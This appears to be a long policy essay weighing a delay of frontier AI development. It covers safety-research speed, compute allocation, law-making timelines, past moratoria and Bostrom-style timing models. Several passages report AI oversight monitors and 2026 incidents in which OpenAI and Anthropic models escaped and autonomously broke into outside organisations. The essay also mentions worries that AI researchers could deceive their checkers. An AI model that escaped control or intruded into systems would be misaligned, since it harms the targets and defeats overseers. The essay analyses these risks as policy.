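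It is uncertain whether AI will speed up safety and capability research equally. Models have so far been better at tasks whose answers are easy to verify than at tasks that call for judgment. A developer can measure within days whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but has no known answers to check against when testing whether the model is hiding its intentions. This suggests that AI will help capability research more. Irving thinks people overrate this obstacle in general, and he expects theoretical alignment work to be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs.

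### Measurements from inside the AI companies

In the November instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Watching a long safety test overnight resembles the monitoring tasks, but designing the test takes a different skill, and success at monitoring is weak evidence of it.

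Anthropic began publishing its own figures in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of its agents and the division of computing power. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

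To calculate the 26 percent figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each category AI was doing, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The figure is therefore an AI's judgment of AI's contribution. It also covers research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributes to alignment research.

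Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort. Even so, the company could give safety several times as much computing power by diverting it from other research, without taking any from customers, though it is unclear whether its safety researchers could use that much productively.

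The evidence on oversight is harder to interpret. In August an automatic monitor at Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents carried them out and blocked about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that dangerous actions are rare or that the monitor misses most of them. A second system flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week, and people review the 50 or so that it ranks most urgent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

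*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. This makes it harder to know how much AI could speed up safety research and how close it is to running capability research by itself. The most important number for judging a delay is how much a month of safety research lowers the danger of the next model, and nobody has yet measured it.

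### Should customers or capability research give up the chips?

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take computing power from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research. The calculation uses Gan's hazard model and the same scenario, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety.

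Moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't delay new capabilities, but moving the same number from capability research does. The delay gives researchers longer to learn before each level of capability, but it also exposes people to the models at each level for longer. Customers still lose something, because they get better models later. Gan can therefore compare the two sources by how much risk each removes for a given loss of services.

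In the main version, customers can lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or roughly two months' worth. Raising the safety share to 14.8 percent and keeping it there lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the extra safety research at the beginning lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss of services. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all computing power and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale, about 15 months in. Knowledge gained early protects people from more of the danger ahead. Customers also give up less for it, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

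None of this reduction requires a delay. Letting the company slow capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Delay lowers the risk by more when a regulator is willing to take more from customers. How much more depends on whether customers can immediately use the chips freed when the company reaches the top of the capability scale and no longer needs capability research. If they can, they lose a lot with every month of delay; otherwise they lose little. The table gives the remaining probability of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan found, with the longest delay to any capability in brackets.

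| Services customers give up | Only customers give up chips | Capability research may too, and customers can use its freed chips | Capability research may too, but customers cannot use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% (none) | 51.0% (almost none) | 50.1% (0.5 months) |
| 34.5% | 36.0% (none) | 33.9% (1.0 month) | 28.2% (2.3 months) |
| 69.1% | 30.0% (none) | 21.1% (2.8 months) | 14.5% (5.1 months) |

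Two other quantities can change the answer. The first is how much of safety research depends on time alone. In Gan's scenario, half of learning needs no dedicated computing power, and doubling safety research's share of chips from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated computing power, extra chips would help even less, and the company should slow capability research regardless of what customers could do with the freed chips.

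The other factor is how much computing power capability research already uses. When its share exceeds about 64 percent, cutting it by one percentage point causes so little delay that capability research becomes the better source of computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a company in this position should slow its capability work, though the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use.

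A regulator could choose a good constant division of chips without knowing exactly how productive safety research is. In the cases Gan tests, not knowing this raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points at the smallest budget. Not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities can raise it by up to 5.9 points, so Belrose's observation that safety and capabilities work are hard to separate matters more for this choice.

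The size of the reduction does depend on productivity, which Gan again derives from the AI Futures Project's judgment that risk would fall to 40 percent. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 25 percent and expects research to be comparably effective would calculate a fall to 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches the top of the scale. If the danger continues after that, the best constant division of chips that takes them only from customers leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, because safety research has to protect people for much longer than 18 months.

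### Enhancing human intelligence instead

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping AI development and finding ways to enhance human intelligence, so that the enhanced people can work on alignment. They think even the most brilliant people alive are not intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem. Their plan avoids Belrose's objection, because biologists do not need stronger AI models to study human brains. It also does not rely on alignment research by AIs that might deceive the people who check their work.

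However, Carlsmith estimates that enhancing biological brains would require a delay of more than a decade. Scientists would first have to develop the methods and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment research. AI might speed up the biology, but the enhanced researchers would still be few, and they would think at the speed of biological brains. Carlsmith also worries about how society would treat them and whether some of them would seek power for themselves. At some point they would probably have to experiment on real AI systems, which would bring back the danger the plan was meant to avoid.

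Whole brain emulation might be faster. Scientists would reproduce the workings of a human brain in a computer, accurately enough to preserve the person's abilities and motives. People could copy the emulation and run it faster than a biological brain, so it would have many of an AI researcher's advantages while keeping human values. Carlsmith thinks a trustworthy emulation is still far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so many more staff or help from advanced AI could make a major difference. Even then, he expects slow laboratory experiments to make emulation take longer than building capable AI alignment researchers. He considers those AI researchers the better bet because he finds it plausible enough that people can make them safe.

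## Do governments and the public catch up during a delay?

Safety research can show a company how to build a less dangerous model, but getting the company to use the method usually takes a law or strong public pressure. Many supporters of a delay want one because they think governments could control AI if they had time to act.

### How long does a law take?

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei points out that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act. He thinks governments often have good reasons to be slow, since they hold grave powers and shouldn't use them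 hastily, but he worries that the first policy responses are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The dates of three laws give a rough check on that estimate. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU AI Act is much broader and phases in its duties over several years. The table shows the number of months from each law's first official text to the day its duties apply.

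| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Applies from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, main high-risk duties | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 79, originally 63 |

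California looks fast because its legislators had already worked on a stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. If we count from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years, about as long as New York.

A 12-month pause would have covered the whole passage of SB 53, a little over half that of the RAISE Act and about a fifth of the time the EU originally planned for its high-risk duties. By comparison, in six months Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. The two state laws mainly require disclosure, whereas Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing of the strongest models and a government power to block unsafe ones, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. This would require a government to find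 qualified testers and agree on standards, as well as passing a law.

### The deadline the EU moved

Institutions don't always finish their work in the time they get. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. After the Act entered into force in August 2024, companies and governments had two years to prepare for its main duties. Companies were waiting for technical standards, which turn a general duty such as accuracy into tests an engineer can run. The European Commission had asked the EU's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

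The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main duties in November 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. It moved them to December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The EU took eight months to adopt the postponement, compared with more than three years to pass the original law.

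The postponement may have been sensible, since companies would otherwise have had to guess how to comply. But the committees writing the standards were behind schedule, and slower AI progress would not have given them more experts. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied on schedule in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice for these models, which appeared about ten weeks late but before the rules applied. That job was narrower and concerned far fewer companies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, someone who wants a pause to give regulators time should be able to say which office will do the work and what it will produce.

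### Would slower AI mean slower governments?

Another objection is that governments respond to what AI can visibly do. If AI advances more slowly, alarming events happen later, and so does the political response.

Amodei's account of 2023 and 2024 supports this. Anthropic already suspected that AI would become as important as nuclear weapons, but to most policymakers it looked more like the latest consumer app. Even willing lawmakers would have struggled to write a good law, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary safety rules. When a company fixes a list of requirements in advance, Amodei writes, the ones that matter least can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while the biggest risks may not be on the list. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until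 it is too late to manage them easily.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, for example, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments started to discuss some during the negotiations, and the European Parliament pressed for much more demanding ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the EU would probably have passed the law without demanding rules for these models.

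A slowdown can help even if governments act only after a visible incident. Suppose an alarming incident happens in month 12, AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe in month 24, and legislators need 24 months after the incident to pass a law and bring it into force. The law takes effect in month 36, a year too late. If AI advances at half the speed, the incident happens in month 24, and the law takes effect in month 48, just as AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. The gap closes because the slowdown delays the dangerous capability by 24 months but the incident by only 12, while legislators still need the same time to respond.

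A fixed one-year pause, by contrast, helps only if it comes after the incident. It then delays the danger but not the law, so the law is in place in time. A pause before the incident delays the incident, the law and the danger equally, so the time between the law and the danger doesn't change.

The objection holds fully only if every stage of lawmaking depends on advances in AI capability, for instance if legislators lose interest unless new and worse incidents keep happening.

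### What happened after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April. Meta disclosed a similar intrusion, and politicians now had several public, documented cases to respond to.

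Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls. In a January Fox News poll, 59 percent held this view. In four polls from September and October, between 55 and 77 percent thought AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Differences in wording explain some of the spread. The 77 percent figure comes from a question about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", a condition that makes restraint sound more reasonable.

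The Fox poll and an October poll by The Economist and YouGov are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, since both asked registered voters whether AI was moving too quickly. The share who said yes rose from 59 to 71 percent overall and from 64 to 82 percent among Democrats, but only from 54 to 59 percent among Republicans. Fox asked about the use of AI and The Economist about AI advancing, so the wording may account for some of the change. The gap between the parties may also reflect President Trump's public dismissal of the issue.

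People also had concerns about AI that did not depend on models escaping. On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, Americans in 42 states held 142 protests against data centres. Two days was too little time to organise these in response to the attack. The protesters worried about electricity bills, noise and water. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres by executive order. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) cites a Minnesota truck driver who says his main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. Local disputes and job losses can therefore build support for restraint before AI does anything catastrophic, although the resulting laws may not address loss of control.

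Congress's first reaction was quick. By 23 July, House members had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, with audits and incident reports for the largest developers. But they drew it from a broader existing bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so the incident gave them a good moment to introduce text they had mostly already written.

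Then progress stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no bill had enough support to pass. Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by then, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocked it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner's office said the objection came from Ted Cruz. The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026) reported that Cruz's separate talks with the Democrat Amy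 Klobuchar were at a standstill and that their committee would not act before the November election. The White House meanwhile signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

More evidence of danger might not have removed these obstacles. Members disagreed about China, whether federal law should override state laws, and whether companies could police themselves. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told senators that the incidents were "our warning shots". Republican Joni Ernst and Democrat Gary Peters still worried that slowing down would help China, while Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

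By December the proposals were considerably stronger. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills, each of which would set up a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so for three years. One bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

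The record fits a mixed account, in which the political response depends on both incidents and time. A visible incident helped move AI safety up the agenda, as the objection predicts, but the argument, drafting and electioneering that followed took months. Some of the renewed pressure in September also came from people rather than new capabilities. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) links the senators' inquiries partly to an Anthropic researcher who resigned that week and accused AI companies of putting competition before safety. Amodei's call for slower development came two days later. Insiders can speed up the political response by speaking publicly, so it depends on effort as well.

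Elections also follow a calendar, whatever the pace of AI development, so a delay that spans one preserves voters' chance to replace legislators who ignored them. That chance may not help much on AI, since AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle it.

Companies acted faster than Congress. OpenAI published a detailed report on the attack within about six weeks, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training runs. But these steps were voluntary, and the companies largely decided what to investigate and disclose. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public. Governments cannot respond to incidents they don't know about, which is a good argument for the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even if those laws do little else to restrain developers.

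### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous work before. In the 1970s biologists held off on some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or deadly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear weapons tests between 1958 and 1961.

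| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the time for? | Judging the hazards and finding ways to contain them | Weighing risks against benefits and designing a review procedure | Negotiating a test ban and a way to detect cheating |
| Who did the work? | Biologists, then a committee of the main US funder | An advisory board, consultants and officials | Diplomats, physicists and seismologists |
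| Did they finish? | Yes, on a narrow question | They produced a procedure that later proved inadequate | No |
| What ended the pause? | Guidelines that matched precautions to hazards | The new review procedure | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

The recombinant DNA pause is the most successful of the three. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for more hazardous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this approach into formal guidelines in June 1976. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Biologists could develop these without doing any of the postponed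 experiments, so the safety work needed time and effort but no progress in the dangerous field.

The scientists succeeded partly because they limited the question. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright shows that the organisers concentrated on laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of human genetic engineering. The hazards also turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the funder soon began to relax its guidelines. Asilomar therefore cannot show whether two years of work would have been enough against a danger as serious as the one people fear from AI.

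It also involved few commercial interests. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public grants, so a funder could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Berg argued in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that scientists from public institutions have to address such concerns early, before corporations dominate the research. Corporations already dominate frontier AI, and by 2026 they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing infrastructure.

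The US pause in funding for gain-of-function research shows how long a review can take even when it has a clear task. The White House announced the pause in October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories. An advisory board recommended a policy in May 2016, following a lengthy analysis of risks and benefits by consultants. Officials took until December 2017 to adopt a review procedure and restart the funding. The pause lasted 38 months, although it initially affected only 21 projects and the National Institutes of Health let 10 of them resume early. In 2023 the same board concluded that the procedure covered too little research. In May 2025 President Trump halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function studies.

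This pause restricted only federal money, so privately funded scientists could continue. Almost all frontier AI work is private. An AI pause would therefore need a law or an agreement between companies, which is harder to obtain than a change in grant policy.

The nuclear moratorium began under public pressure. Robert Divine's history *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) describes how fear of radioactive fallout helped push the governments towards a test ban. Their negotiators then had to solve a technical problem, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had used data from only one fully contained underground test to estimate how well a detection network would work. Further American explosions that October suggested that their estimates were too optimistic, so the United States wanted more inspections,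 which the Soviet Union resisted.

In this case the work did depend partly on the activity that the governments had stopped, because seismologists could improve their instruments during the moratorium but could not record new nuclear explosions. Kai-Henrik Barth's *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) describes how US government money for detection research transformed the discipline, but the improvements came too late for the negotiators. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded more than 50 devices in just over two months. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree how to verify a ban on them.

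A pause in AI development would be harder to check than a pause in nuclear testing. Other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but they cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. The moratorium stopped nuclear tests but not the production of weapons, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. A pause that covered only the training of new models could likewise leave companies free to run many more copies of the models they already had.

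## When should a delay come, and how long should it last?

The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gave up less than two years of work on a few questions. A pause in AI development could mean giving up far more, because many people expect advanced AI to cure diseases that now kill millions every year. The best length for a delay depends on how that loss compares with the safety that researchers gain in each additional month.

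### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence would eventually let doctors prevent most of these deaths, they would still need years for clinical trials and manufacturing. Delaying superintelligence by a year would therefore delay the treatments by a year too, and roughly another year's worth of people would die in the meantime.

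A delay also prolongs the danger from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, which adds up to about 10 percent over a century. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent, but the chance that a world without advanced AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50 percent, or at least 0.7 percent a year if spread evenly. The second figure includes social collapse as well as extinction, however, and he expects most of these problems to take generations to become critical, so a pause of a few years would add little to the risk. He still favours short, carefully designed pauses.

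A delay also postpones the other benefits advanced AI might provide, such as better health, more wealth and less tedious work. People who live through the delay receive these benefits late, but people who die during it never receive them. Deaths are therefore the largest factor in any calculation about the interests of people alive today.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. He leaves out future people and considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. He compares AI development to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. He prefers this to the comparison critics often make with Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play.

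His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

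One reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, and that he doesn't call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The model also doesn't include the option of waiting, so it can't be used as evidence against a delay.

He then lets the launch date vary. The risk of catastrophe at launch falls by a fixed fraction every year as safety research advances, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, so the average person has 40 years left to live. The table shows the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today.

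| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | never launch |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

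The percentages in the first column are fractions of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall cuts a 50 percent risk to 45 percent. Very productive research shortens the best delay because researchers finish most of the work quickly. Very unproductive research usually shortens it too, because people die during a wait that barely reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and research productivity is between these extremes. Bostrom concludes that the best delay for people now alive is usually a few years at most.

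### When to stop waiting

A calculation simpler than Bostrom's own model illustrates where such numbers come from. Suppose the only thing that matters is surviving until safe superintelligence exists. The yearly risk of dying while waiting is m. The risk that the launch goes wrong, P, starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate r of 10 percent a year.

Waiting a little longer has two effects:

- The launch becomes safer. The gain is r × P a year, which at the start is 10 percent of 50, or 5 percentage points.
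- Some people die first. They lose only the chance they would have had of surviving the launch, which is 1 − P, so the loss is m × (1 − P) a year. With m at 2.5 percent, the loss at the start is 1.25 points.

Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

P = m / (m + r)

With m at 2.5 percent, this happens when P reaches 20 percent, after about nine years. Another year would then remove 2 points of AI risk and cost 2 points in deaths. The answer changes a great deal with m:

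| Yearly risk while waiting | What the rate describes | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of the delay | Chance of reaching safe superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | a person, using Bostrom's rate | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 0.75% | a person, using Carlsmith's rate | 7% | 20 years | 80% |
| 0.1% | civilisation, using Carlsmith's rate | 1% | 39 years | 95% |

An immediate launch would give a 50 percent chance in every row.

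Carlsmith estimates an individual's annual risk of death by dividing the roughly 60 million deaths in a year by a world population of 8 billion. Bostrom instead chooses the constant rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, which is 2.5 percent. The actual death rate is low for most of the population and climbs steeply with age. Bostrom's rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Carlsmith's rate understates deaths during a long delay, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If safety research removed 10 percent of the risk each year, the best delay for people now alive would probably be between 9 and 20 years.

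Carlsmith uses his two rates to derive a rough threshold for when delay is worthwhile. Even if safe superintelligence would remove all other causes of death and all other existential risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts individuals or civilisation. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. This applies to an idealized slowdown that governments could start and stop rationally and without side effects.

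The background risk may not stay constant either. Carlsmith thinks the danger of a biological catastrophe could rise as AI makes the necessary skills more widely available, which would make waiting more dangerous later on. He mentions this as a reason to pause earlier, if at all. On the other hand, safe superintelligence might not remove the other risks immediately, in which case delaying it would add less risk than the calculation assumes.

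By the same threshold, a delay can also last too long. Some supporters of a pause would lift it only after a formal proof of safety or a near-total scientific consensus, and Carlsmith warns that such absolute standards can increase the total risk. In the bottom row of the table, a government that held out for a risk of 0.1 percent instead of proceeding at 1 percent would have to wait another 23 years. During that time, civilisation would face a risk of about 2.3 percent from other threats, while the risk from AI would fall by 0.9 percentage points.

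### Longer lives, better lives and impatience

Bostrom tests whether his result holds under more realistic assumptions about what people want. His basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years when, for example, AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

If people care less about the distant future, they have less reason to gamble on gaining centuries of additional life. Discounting each future year by 3 percent lengthens the best delay to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as it is now, people have more to gain from an early launch, and the best delay shrinks to 6.7 years. If life would be ten times as good, the best delay is 4.1 years. Further improvements change the delay little, because the main concern is then surviving until the launch and through it.

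Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately, which suggests that an additional year matters less to someone who already expects a very long life. When Bostrom adds this caution to the version with lives twice as good, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even the best launch date in these models can be very dangerous. In this case, it still carries a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

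The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that a government that prioritizes the worst off should accept an earlier launch. He rejects the opposite view, that nobody gains much from living past about 70, arguing that old age would be far more attractive without illness and decline.

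### Future generations and the objections to Bostrom

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion. He considers the enormous number of happy people that an advanced civilisation could support across the reachable universe. He concludes that utilitarians should maximize the probability that this future happens at all, however long it takes, even though each year of delay means that some of these people never exist. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1 percent of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it.

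The two papers are compatible because they count different people. A delay can deprive someone alive today of their only chance of a much longer life, but it takes away only a tiny part of humanity's possible future. In practice, the 2003 argument doesn't justify waiting millions of years, since some other catastrophe would probably destroy civilisation first. This is why the bottom row of the illustration gives 39 years and not ten million.

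In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's newer paper for leaving out future generations, which he finds especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work made so many people care about them. He also thinks Bostrom replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

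Jan Kulveit argued in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an analysis limited to existing people should give some weight to the future, because many of those people want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue after them.

Another participant calculated how much concern for future generations could lengthen the delay. For a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of eight months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The AI risk at launch would then be about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after eight months. None of Bostrom's adjustments for impatience, quality of life or caution moves the best delay in this case beyond four years.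 Concern for descendants therefore matters more here than the details that take up most of the paper.

Others in the discussion doubted that people care that much. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants, when asked most directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. But people would need to care only moderately to accept the 10 percent sacrifice, especially when it still leaves them with a thousand years.

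Bostrom answered several of these criticisms. He says that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethical position and thinks philosophers should work out what each part implies. To the objection about children, he replied that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. This addresses concern for living children, but not the wish that humanity should continue. He also noted that a doctor can work out which operation would be best for a patient and still leave the decision to the patient. This is compatible with Häggström's demand for consent, but Häggström fears that policymakers will remember the advice to hurry and forget the qualifications.

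Critics also questioned the claim that people need superintelligence to live much longer. Bostrom shows that medical progress without it would change his answer. For instance, if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is, although it could matter more than almost anything else in the model. Some suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them.

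Bostrom agreed that preservation and research on ageing would both be good ways to lengthen the best delay. He thinks existing preservation methods may already work, but almost nobody uses them, and research on ageing has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up that research, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

### Should a pause come early or late?

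Alexander describes a "surgical pause" in Astral Codex Ten. A developer has limited time to work on safety before a rival overtakes it, so it should use that time when it helps most. Since alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, the best time to pause would be just before AI becomes dangerous.

Bostrom builds this idea into a more detailed model. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can examine the actual system and use it to help with the research. He assumes they then make rapid progress until they run out of easier problems. In one version of the model, AI risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

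In this version, researchers nearly halve the risk in the first 1.3 years, for example from 50 percent to about 26 percent. Progress then slows so much that waiting longer would do people now alive more harm than good, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 80 percent or more, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

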